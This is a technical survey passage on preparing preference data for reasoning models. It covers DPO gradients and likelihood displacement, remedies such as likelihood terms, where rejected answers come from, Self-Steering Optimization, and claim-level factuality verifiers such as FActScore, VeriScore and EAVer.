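Drawing two samples per question keeps out most hard questions but loses half of the medium ones. Drawing sixteen is harmful only if a single success is enough to admit a question. With a stricter rule, sixteen samples separate hard questions from medium ones better than two do. Rao and colleagues tested large samples only with the permissive rule, so their results are evidence against relying on rare successes, not against drawing sixteen samples. The stricter rule requires about eight times as much sampling as drawing two answers per question. A developer can reduce this by drawing four answers first and continuing only if at least one passes, but this loses a few usable questions.

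When the model never solves a question, the reference answer or tests need checking before the question is treated as hard. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics, checked the answer keys in its dataset by having GPT-OSS-120B solve every question. One attempt confirmed about 80 per cent of the keys. The remaining questions got four more attempts, and a key was accepted if any of them matched, which confirmed another 8 per cent. By the same reasoning as for sampled answers, these later matches are less trustworthy than the first ones, and requiring two matches out of four would be safer.

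For hard questions with sound references, the developer can try a repair that includes the failed attempt and a final check, or sample again once the model has improved. Whatever the limits, people should read some of the accepted answers to both the hardest and the easiest questions. The calculation predicts the most false positives among the hardest, but the SWE-Gym audit found many among the easiest too. People should do this reading because the model judges in Rao and colleagues' audit missed at least half of what the experts found.

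## What a model learns from a correct and an incorrect answer

A correctly labeled preference pair can teach the model little or even make it worse. DPO trains on the relative likelihood of the correct and incorrect answers, so the loss can fall without the correct answer becoming more likely. Whether this harms the model depends on the loss function and on the source of the incorrect answer.

### The gradient of the DPO loss

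For one pair, the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$. The margin $m = \beta[\Delta_\theta(x,y_c) - \Delta_\theta(x,y_r)]$ compares how far the log-probabilities of the two answers have shifted since training began. Write $g_c$ for the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and $g_r$ for that of the rejected answer's. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,(g_c - g_r).$$

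Each training step combines an update that by itself would raise the chosen answer's probability with an equally weighted update that by itself would lower the rejected answer's.

The factor $1-\sigma(m)$ is the pair's weight. At the start of training the margin is zero, so every pair has a weight of one half, including the mislabelled ones. The weight falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and to 0.02 at a margin of 4. The reference model affects only this weight, not the direction of the pair's gradient.

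Adding the same amount to both shifts leaves the margin unchanged. The table shows four outcomes with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Shift of the chosen answer | Shift of the rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +60 | +20 | 4 | 0.018 |
| +20 | −20 | 4 | 0.018 |
| 0 | −40 | 4 | 0.018 |
| −20 | −60 | 4 | 0.018 |

In the last row, the model has become about 500 million times less likely to write the correct answer word for word. In an answer of 400 tokens, that makes each token only about 5 per cent less likely on average. But the loss curve looks the same as in the first row, and Lanchantin and colleagues note that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward.

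### Why both answers can become less likely

To a first approximation, a small step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the two log-probabilities by

$$\delta \log \pi_\theta(y_c) = k\,\big(\lVert g_c\rVert^2 - g_c \cdot g_r\big), \qquad \delta \log \pi_\theta(y_r) = k\,\big(g_c \cdot g_r - \lVert g_r\rVert^2\big),$$

with $k = \eta\beta(1-\sigma(m))$. The product $g_c \cdot g_r$ measures how much a change that helps one answer also helps the other. The gap between the answers grows by $k\lVert g_c - g_r\rVert^2$, which is never negative. But the chosen answer becomes less likely whenever $g_c \cdot g_r$ is larger than $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$. If $\lVert g_c\rVert^2 = 1$, $\lVert g_r\rVert^2 = 5$ and $g_c \cdot g_r = 2$, the chosen answer falls by $k$ and the rejected one by $3k$.

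DPO often raises or lowers the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers together. *ChainPrune* (2026) explains this by noting that a language model uses the same parameters for all answers, and that two solutions to one problem share much of their text. A model with a separate adjustable score for every possible answer would not have this problem.

In preference training, the average log-probability of the chosen answers can fall even as the loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

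Both kinds appeared when they trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", and the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as "yes" took its place. OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", but the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. The researchers explain that the update follows the difference between the vectors for the two tokens, and if the tokens are similar, that difference can have little to do with the meaning they share.

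They derived a score that predicts the effect from the model's internal vectors. Let $s_c$ be the sum of the vectors over the positions of the chosen answer, and $s_r$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = s_c \cdot s_r - \lVert s_c\rVert^2,$$

which has the same form as the condition above. Computing it takes one pass over the dataset without any training. When the researchers trained models on groups of pairs with different scores, the chosen answers lost most in the highest-scoring group and gained in the lowest. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one. That may help explain why reasoning declined in *ChainPrune*'s experiments when the chosen answers were the short ones.

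In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then trained it to prefer refusals. In most pairs, both answers were refusals. The training instead lowered the model's refusal rate on these prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES prevented the drop. The closest equivalent in reasoning data is a pair of correct answers, which occurs on easy questions when a verifier wrongly rejects one of them.

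The loss also does not control where the lost probability goes. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that DPO has no preference signal for an answer that never appears in the data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that this matters more in mathematics, where only a few responses are correct. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test data too.

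A correct solution can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one particular derivation doesn't measure the model's chance of solving the problem. If that probability falls, the model may have become worse at solving it, or it may just have shifted to another correct wording. Only the accuracy of freshly sampled answers can distinguish the two cases.

### Supporting the chosen answer

Several 2024 papers added a term to the loss to keep the chosen answer likely. DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* (2024), applies a penalty only when the chosen answer falls below its starting probability:

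$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(m - \beta\lambda \max(0, -\Delta_\theta(x,y_c))\big).$$

With $\lambda = 5$, the loss in the last row of the earlier table rises from 0.018 to about 6. The other three rows do not change.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, instead rewarded a likely chosen answer at all times:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_c|}\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x).$$

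The added term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer, divided by that answer's length. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers sampled 30 answers per question from Llama-2-70B-Chat. They compared the final answers with the reference answers, formed ten pairs per question and trained with $\alpha = 1$. They used a similar procedure for MATH and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table gives percentage accuracy after one round.

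| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Imitating the chosen answers | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Adding the likelihood term to DPO raised accuracy by 11 points on GSM8K, 5 on MATH and 2 on ARC. Training the model to imitate the chosen answers before DPO was not an adequate substitute. On MATH, imitation alone achieved most of the full method's gain, so the rejected answers contributed little. They contributed a lot on GSM8K, possibly because imitation alone also raised the probability of the rejected answers, which resemble the chosen ones.

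Plain DPO still raised GSM8K accuracy by 6 points while the log-probability of its chosen answers fell, so displacement does not always lower accuracy. Pang and colleagues then repeatedly sampled new pairs from the latest model and trained on them, reaching 81.6 per cent after four rounds. Accuracy was 78.0 per cent after the second round, compared with 74.8 per cent after a single round on twice as many pairs, which suggests that sampling new answers from the trained model helped more than adding answers from the original one. Pang and colleagues leave open whether the term is needed when the answers come from other models.

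*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports log-probabilities from a comparable run. At one point in training, they were −166 for the chosen answers and −350 for the rejected ones without the term, and −126 and −222 with it. The term kept the correct answers more likely than they were without it, even though the gap between chosen and rejected answers was smaller, at 96 instead of 184.

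### Tests from 2026

Later gains have not always been as large as those reported in 2024. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with 20 variants of DPO, five runs each, on pairs the model had generated for GSM8K. After correction for the number of comparisons, no variant, including DPO-Positive, was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8 per cent.

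This is weaker evidence against the remedy than it appears from the headline. ORPO, which combines imitation of the chosen answer with a preference loss, gained 4.12 points, but its p-value of 0.013 did not meet the strict threshold of 0.0026. With five runs per variant and a standard deviation of 2.3 points among the DPO runs, the study could easily miss a real gain of that size.

The ranking of the methods changed with model size. SimPO, which drops the reference model and divides log-probabilities by length, was the worst of the main methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8 per cent and DPO scored 83.9. Answer format may account for part of such differences, since the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7 per cent before training under strict answer extraction and 62.9 per cent under a more flexible rule. Five methods that differed by 19 points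 on GSM8K were half a point apart on MATH.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) shows that keeping the chosen answer likely doesn't protect everything else. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs about financial filings, using a length-normalised DPO loss with a likelihood term of weight 0.5. The chosen answers stayed about as likely as before, and more than 96 per cent of the growth in the margin came from making the rejected answers less likely.

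Across eight runs, accuracy barely changed at extracting fields from filings (−0.55 points), but it fell by 3.5 points at writing tool calls and by 30 points at sorting queries into five categories. The preference data contained no examples of the sorting task, whose answers are single labels, while most of the chosen answers were about 200 words long. Yuan did not train a model without the likelihood term, so we can't tell whether the term reduced these drops in accuracy.

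Other researchers have changed the drift penalty. DPO's derivation penalises drift from the reference model on every possible answer. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the same loss can also be derived from a problem that penalises drift only on the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in it, the best solutions to that problem cut the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answer to at most 37 per cent ($1/e$) of their starting values. Displacement can therefore occur in an optimal solution and is not necessarily a failure of the training algorithm.

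Their alternative, SquaredPO, gives each answer its own $\beta$, which doubles when the answer's probability halves. They compared it with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under DPO, 99.6 per cent of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass through the data became even less likely in each of the next three. The DPO model's summaries beat those of the starting model 51.8 per cent of the time after one pass, 45.0 per cent after two and 34.7 per cent after four. SquaredPO's win rate stayed near 51 per cent throughout.

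SquaredPO therefore helped only with repeated passes over the data. After one pass, DPO did at least as well. This is mildly reassuring about Qwen2.5's single epoch, but the experiment tested summarising posts rather than reasoning, and it used a weak drift penalty ($\beta = 0.01$).

The margin is also a poor guide for choosing training settings. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three 7-billion-parameter models with many values of $\beta$. For LLaMA-2, the margin had a correlation of −0.91 with performance on logic tests, so picking the setting with the largest margin would have tended to produce a worse reasoner.

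### Whose errors to reject

Rejected answers can come from the model itself, from another model, or from a model instructed to make an error. The argument for using the model's own errors is that making an answer less likely changes behaviour only if the model would otherwise write something like it. In Rao and colleagues' work on repairing failed solutions, replacing the model's failed attempt with a random rejected answer lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

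A drawback is that a model's wrong solutions tend to resemble its correct ones, and similarity drives displacement. But the resemblance also makes the pair informative, because the two answers differ less in ways unrelated to the error. Choosing very different answers to avoid displacement would bring back differences in length and style that the model can learn instead of the error. For reasoning data, adding a likelihood term therefore seems a better first remedy than discarding all similar pairs, though Razin and colleagues found filtering more effective for refusals.

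Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, sampled up to five answers to each of 2,000 GSM8K problems from Llama 3.1 8B and paired its correct solutions with its own errors. After plain DPO, its accuracy on 350 test problems rose from 83.1 to 86.6 per cent, a difference of about 12 problems that chance could explain. Asked to check its wrong answers, the model recognised about 40 of 59 as wrong before training but only 21 of 47 afterwards. The remaining errors may have been harder to spot, but learning to write correct solutions clearly did not teach the model to recognise incorrect ones. The researchers also argue that artificial errors may miss realistic failures, but they did not train on artificial errors for comparison.

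A model can improve by training on pairs of solutions from weaker models, even if nobody has checked the solutions. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B on pairs of mathematics solutions from two weaker models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. They always labelled the solution from the larger of the two as the better one, without checking either. This improved Nemotron about as much as training on pairs of verified correct and incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Training Nemotron to imitate the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made it worse, so the gain came from the contrast between the paired solutions, not from the quality of the preferred ones.

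They also tested how much correctness mattered. Using solutions by Nemotron-4B to the same 3,500 problems, they built four datasets, one for each combination of correct and incorrect answers as the chosen and rejected answers in a pair. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1 per cent on mathematics before training. Training on pairs that favoured a correct answer over an incorrect one gave the best result, 73.0, and pairs of two incorrect answers gave the worst, 71.9. Even pairs that favoured the incorrect answer over the correct one gave a score between these two.

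Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. That does not easily explain why training on the pairs helps in both directions, because reversing a pair also reverses any difference in quality. A side effect of training on these texts, such as more consistent formatting, would explain it better. The differences are also small, about half the standard deviation that Li found between DPO runs on another model. A gain of one or two points after DPO is therefore not evidence that the labels were correct.

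The choice of model mattered more outside mathematics. The researchers kept the 3-billion-parameter model's answers as the rejected ones and took the chosen ones from increasingly strong models. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but science and coding scores rose. A judge also rated, out of 5, how well each step followed from the last. The gap in these ratings between chosen and rejected answers grew from 0.96 points at first to 2.08 with the strongest model.

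Deliberately written errors are the easiest to produce and control, but a model can often distinguish them from correct answers by superficial features. Yuan created rejected answers by swapping one tool name for another, or by cutting a good answer to half its length and removing the numbers and dates. A model can learn to avoid such texts without learning to avoid the mistakes it would make itself.

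Pushing down text that the model would never write can also have side effects. Suppose that at some position in a rejected answer, after it has diverged from the chosen one, the model gives four possible tokens probabilities of 70, 20, 9 and 1 per cent, and the rejected answer contains the least likely one. Lowering that token's log-probability by gradient descent raises the raw scores of the other three in proportion to their current probabilities. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are about 80, 14, 6 and 0.2 per cent. The most likely token becomes more likely, while the second and third become less likely although neither was rejected. Yuan cites an analysis by Ren and Sutherland, who call this the squeezing effect. It does little harm when the most likely token is right, but when that token is wrong, it can reinforce an error that isn't in the data.

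### Self-Steering Optimization

Self-Steering Optimization is a method for generating both the chosen and the rejected answer to specification while keeping the rejected one close to what the model would normally produce. The Qwen team cites it when describing Qwen2.5's signals as "both learnable and reliable". Xiang and colleagues use different terms for these two properties. They define accuracy as the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is better than the rejected one, and call data on-policy if the answers lie in the model's high-probability region. They argue that inaccurate pairs push the model in the wrong direction and that improbable rejected answers waste the negative half of the gradient.

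The method has four steps:

1. For each query $x$, a language model (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in the main experiments) writes a good instruction and a bad one. For a request to arrange some similes in order, the good instruction asks for a clear, step-by-step answer, and the bad one asks for something vague that ignores the request.
2. The policy model answers the query with the good instruction ($y^+$), with the bad one ($y^-$) and with neither ($y^o$).
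3. The researchers train a copy of the policy model on these answers to act as a data generator.
4. The generator writes the final pairs, and the policy model trains on them with ordinary DPO.

The generator's loss has two parts. Let $x^+$ and $x^-$ be the query with the good and the bad instruction, and let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x, a, b)$ be the loss for preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$. Then

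$$\mathcal{L}^+ = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x^+, y^+, y^-) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(x^+, y^+),$$

$$\mathcal{L}^- = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x^-, y^o, y^+) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(x^-, y^o),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuning loss and $\gamma = 0.1$. The first part widens the gap between good and bad answers. The second trains the generator to respond to a bad instruction with something like the model's ordinary answer $y^o$. If it used the deliberately bad answer $y^-$ instead, the rejected texts could drift into regions the policy model never visits. That version scored 3 to 4 points lower on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's.

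The researchers trained the generator on 8,000 queries from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and the policy models on pairs for all 60,000 queries. The table shows results for two versions of Qwen2-7B. The third column shows results from training with UltraFeedback's existing labels, and the fourth shows results from training with contrasting instructions but no trained generator. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates corrected for length, and the others are accuracies, all in per cent.

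| Test | Before | UltraFeedback labels | Contrasting instructions | Self-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model: AlpacaEval 2.0 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 37.7 | 43.0 |
| GSM8K | 78.5 | 84.3 | 83.8 | 84.7 |
| MATH | 44.6 | 46.7 | 50.8 | 52.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.1 | 71.1 | 70.9 | 71.0 |
| Instruct model: AlpacaEval 2.0 | 19.5 | 20.4 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 82.3 | 78.1 | 78.5 |
| MATH | 40.0 | 42.9 | 42.1 | 44.2 |
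| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 71.2 |

The clearest gains are in preference evaluations judged by GPT-4. Most of the gain comes from the contrasting instructions, and the trained generator adds 2 to 5 points. Reasoning results are mixed. MATH scores improved for both models, but GSM8K fell by 2.5 points for the one Alibaba had already aligned. Scores on the knowledge test did not change, and Xiang and colleagues had not expected this amount of data to improve knowledge.

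Accuracy was also checked using preferences. GPT-4 compared the chosen and rejected answers for 200 queries, in both orders, and by this measure the trained generator's pairs were at least as accurate as those from instructions alone. The answers were not checked against references, and no code was run. The paper therefore supports the general idea that pairs should be both accurate and on-policy, but it did not test verified reasoning answers like those in Qwen2.5's offline stage, and it offers no evidence that such pairs improve factuality.

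## Checking factual claims against evidence

A preference pair about facts needs a label marking the more accurate answer, and no simple program can supply it. Answer matching needs a single final result, which a biography doesn't have, and a model can write countless correct biographies of the same person. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that long answers have no precise check comparable to symbolic computation for mathematics or execution for code. Developers therefore split a long answer into claims and look for evidence on each.

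Answers to short questions are easier to check, because a developer can store the answer to "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" and compare the model's answer with it, although a correct answer may be worded differently. But a model's accuracy on short questions doesn't reliably predict the accuracy of its long answers. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check biographies written by three commercial systems, and the claims near the end were clearly less accurate than those at the start. Biographies tend to open with widely documented facts such as nationality and profession, and an early error can lead to later ones. Judging each sentence as a whole would still be too coarse, because 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

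### Truth and support

A claim is true if it matches the world, and supported if a particular text backs it up. Suppose a user supplies a report that gives a town's population as 40,000 when the real figure is 60,000. A summary that repeats 40,000 is supported by the report but false. Every check against evidence measures support, so errors in the source can make its labels wrong. Min and colleagues acknowledge this by defining accuracy relative to a source that the reader trusts.

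Judging is hard even with the source at hand. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested judges without a search engine. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on sound and on faulty answers) of 81.6 per cent at spotting contradictions of real-world facts and 82.7 per cent at spotting content that a supplied text contradicted or did not support.

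On this second task, gpt-6-sol missed only 5.9 per cent of the faulty answers but flagged 28.8 per cent of the sound ones. Perplexity Decider, a much cheaper model, had the same balanced accuracy but missed 31.5 per cent of the faulty answers and flagged only 3.2 per cent of the sound ones. Two judges with the same balanced accuracy could therefore introduce opposite errors into training data.

### The standard procedure

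Most verifiers for long answers follow the same steps:

1. Split the answer into short claims.
2. Keep those that evidence could confirm or refute, and drop opinions, advice and fiction.
3. Retrieve passages about each claim from an encyclopedia or the web.
4. Judge, usually with a language model, whether the passages support the claim.
5. Compute factual precision from the verdicts.

If $A_y$ is the set of claims in answer $y$ and $S(y)$ is the number with support, factual precision is

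$$P(y) = \frac{S(y)}{|A_y|}.$$

Min and colleagues introduced this measure as FActScore and tested it on biographies, using Wikipedia as the source. When people checked the claims, InstructGPT scored 42.5 per cent, ChatGPT 58.3 and Perplexity's search-based system 71.5. The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether a claim has support, that the source does not contradict itself, and that all claims matter equally. An invented murder conviction therefore lowers an answer's score no more than a birth date that is one day off.

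SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added steps to rewrite vague claims and remove irrelevant ones. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also used Google but extracted only verifiable claims, meaning those that describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it.

Factual precision rewards saying little, since one safe claim scores 100 per cent. SAFE and VeriScore therefore combine it with a measure of coverage. A developer sets a target $K$, usually the median number of claims in comparable answers, and computes

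$$R_K(y) = \min\!\left(\frac{S(y)}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P(y)\,R_K(y)}{P(y) + R_K(y)}.$$

With $K = 20$, an answer with ten claims, all supported, gets a precision of 1, a coverage of 0.5 and a combined score of 0.67. An answer with 20 supported claims out of 25 has a lower precision, 0.8, but a higher combined score, 0.89.

Neither measure requires the claims to address the question. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes wrote one sentence about him and then many correct facts about immigration law. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that, for every method that gives long answers, about two-fifths of those answers contain true but irrelevant claims.

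### Claims that change when they leave the text

A claim can lose the context needed to check it when it is extracted from an answer. For example, FActScore's splitter produced "His notable film credits include The Game" without naming the actor. VeriScore's extractor reads up to three sentences before the current one and one after it so that it can replace pronouns with names. This helps, but the extractor can still distort a claim. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an answer about the difficulties of navigating a rainforest mentioned that unpredictable weather can lead to sudden rainstorms. VeriScore extracted the claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms and labelled it unsupported, so the answer lost a point because of an extraction error.

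Other claims are hard to split into parts that can be checked separately. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. Evidence that he won and evidence that he had this reputation do not establish that the victory strengthened it.

Splitting an answer into claims too finely also changes its score. SAFE split one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If eight of an answer's ten claims are supported and the splitter turns one of those eight into four, precision rises from 80 to 85 per cent although the text is the same.

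The filter for checkable claims can keep too much or remove too much. SAFE kept claims such as "3.2 is a number", and its relevance step removed some that were worth checking. When three raters compared lists of claims from SAFE and VeriScore, they preferred VeriScore's 93 per cent of the time. A missed claim is harder to notice than a useless one because it is left out of the precision calculation entirely. If it was the only false claim in the answer, precision rises to 100 per cent. Rajendhran and colleagues read their own verifier's output on 21 answers and found missed claims in 29 per cent of the answers.

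### Missing and false sources

Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against up to ten search results each. The results supported 55 per cent of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3 per cent, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42 per cent. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so most of the claims with that label are not known to be false. For example, one inconclusive claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned both the tigers and the era, and the researchers could not confirm or refute the claim after a longer search. A model trained on such labels may learn to avoid claims that are hard to find in search snippets, including true but obscure ones.

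A verifier can distinguish evidence that contradicts a claim from evidence that doesn't address it. *LLMpedia* (2026) instructs its judge to answer "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim, and "insufficient" when the evidence doesn't address the claim. Without this rule, the judge tended to treat a lack of evidence as refutation. An omission is still some evidence against a claim when the source should have mentioned the fact. For example, Min and colleagues' annotators rejected a claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* because her Wikipedia page and the film's don't mention each other.

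Sources can also be wrong or disagree. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool called FactReasoner to find errors before correcting them. FactReasoner gives each passage a prior probability of being right, such as 0.99 for a reliable source, and estimates which passages and claims support or contradict one another. It then combines these priors and relationships to compute the probability that each claim is true. One trusted passage can therefore outweigh two doubtful ones, provided the developer has rated the sources correctly.

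In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) checked the same 293 claims twice with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to separate failures of retrieval from failures of judgement. The system first searched small collections of passages chosen by annotators, then all of Wikipedia or, for claims from public debate, a large archive of web pages. Accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower in the second condition. For the claims from public debate, this was partly because the archive lacked at least one of the pages the annotators had cited for 60 of the 99 claims. Letting the model search repeatedly did not recover the loss.

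The first condition is more informative about the judge, because one search delivered complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Accuracy on the three test sets was still only 81, 74 and 65 per cent. The system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, and the judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge abstained on 15 of those 33. On the other 18 it gave a definite verdict, but consistency rules meant to catch careless verdicts changed it to "not enough information". For example, the judge reasoned correctly that the evidence refuted a claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

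### Judges that answer from memory

A language model may judge a claim from memory without using the evidence. In a test by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT estimated the factual precision of InstructGPT's biographies at 82.1 per cent when it had no passages to consult, nearly double the 42.5 per cent that people had found. With passages from Wikipedia, its estimate was 47.6 per cent.

An estimate of the average can be accurate even when many individual labels are wrong. A smaller judge built on LLaMA, combined with a second method, scored InstructGPT at 41.1 per cent, closer to the human figure than ChatGPT's estimate. ChatGPT labelled individual claims more accurately, but most of its errors were false acceptances, which inflated its estimate, while the smaller judge's errors went both ways and cancelled out. An accurate average is enough for ranking models, but choosing between two answers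 to one prompt depends on the individual labels, so a verifier's reported agreement with human averages is weak evidence that it is suitable for labelling training data.

Memory can also override evidence that the judge does receive, for instance when the judge remembers a former office-holder and the passage names the new one. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) builds a test around such conflicts. *FARCA* (2026) checks each verdict for this problem by removing the evidence sentences it most likely depends on and scoring the claim again. If the score hardly changes, the judge would probably have reached the same verdict without those sentences, and the label gets less weight in training. This precaution is sensible, but it also discounts correct verdicts on well-known facts, which a judge can reach without the passage.

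*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) finds that accuracy also depends on how the prompt organises the evidence. Verdicts can change even when the prompt stays the same. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent their judge the same 293 requests a second time, with random sampling switched off, 20 verdicts changed.

### Verifiers in 2026

VeriScore is still in regular use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as the main measure and runs it with GPT-5. But it is slow. Rajendhran and colleagues report that a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims needs about 60 calls to models and search engines, which take about 100 seconds. Chen and colleagues ran these calls in parallel and cut the time from two minutes to under five seconds. Rajendhran and colleagues instead trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to extract and judge all the claims in one pass.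 Its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80, but it was trained on VeriScore's labels, so it can repeat VeriScore's mistakes. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text, skips the search when the model is confident, and reads longer passages than search snippets.

Other developers train the verifier to decide when to search. *OpenFC* (2026) uses reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts and efficient searching. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains it mainly on demonstrations.

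### EAVer

EAVer takes a question and a long answer, lists the answer's claims, and gives each a topic and a confidence level of high, medium or low. If every claim on a topic has high confidence, it judges them all from memory. Otherwise it runs one search for the whole topic, writes a one-line note of the findings, and uses the note to judge each claim. It can reuse the notes for later claims.

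The main training used 1,447 demonstrations by Claude Opus 4.8. This teacher model was given the claims and their labels, and had to reach those labels through real searches without revealing that it had them. Programs discarded demonstrations that had wrong labels, were badly formatted or mentioned the answer key. Having the labels in advance can bias the teacher's notes towards them, and the same weakness affects solutions that a model repairs after being given the reference answer. The labels came from the VeriScore procedure, not from people.

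A second, optional stage used DPO on 794 preference pairs. Zheng and colleagues ran the trained verifier on new answers and looked for wrong verdicts where the evidence it had gathered was sufficient. The faulty transcript became the rejected text. For the chosen one, they copied the transcript and corrected only the wrong labels, so the claims, searches, evidence and notes are identical. The loss also counts only the words that state a verdict. In place of the log-probability of the whole text, it uses

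$$s_\theta(x, y) = \sum_{t \in V(y)} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $V(y)$ is the set of positions at which the words "supported" or "unsupported" state a verdict. The model still reads the evidence, but training cannot reward it for a longer note or an extra search. This removes most of the incidental differences that a model can learn from ordinary pairs.

The correction changes "supported" to "unsupported" in 405 pairs and "unsupported" to "supported" in 389. If every pair had corrected a false acceptance, the model could have lowered the loss by rejecting every claim.

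The next table compares EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B, with other verifiers. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so a verifier can't score well by accepting everything. False support is the share of unsupported claims that the verifier accepts. FIRE keeps searching until it can decide whether a claim is supported. All figures except search counts are percentages.

| Verifier | Searches per answer | VeriFastScore test: macro-F1 | False support | FaStFact-Bench: macro-F1 | False support |
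|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | – | 49.5 | 89.2 | 54.3 | 89.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | – | 65.1 | 68.8 | 72.2 | 42.1 |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.8 | 56.6 | 64.6 | 47.4 |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 63.4 | 64.0 | 62.1 | 65.6 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 63.4 | 55.5 | 60.9 | 50.3 |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 63.4 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 48.1 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 70.6 | 38.3 | 65.0 | 36.3 |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 73.4 | 41.6 | 74.1 | 35.9 |

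EAVer beats the best earlier search-based verifier by 2.9 points on the first test and 4.7 on the second, using a fifth as many searches as VeriFastScore. The second result is stronger evidence because people labelled that test, FaStFact-Bench, and EAVer was not trained on any of it. The labels of the first test come from VeriScore, so the score there measures agreement with another program. VeriScore itself, run with GPT-4.1 for this comparison, scored only 63.4 on labels that its own procedure had produced.

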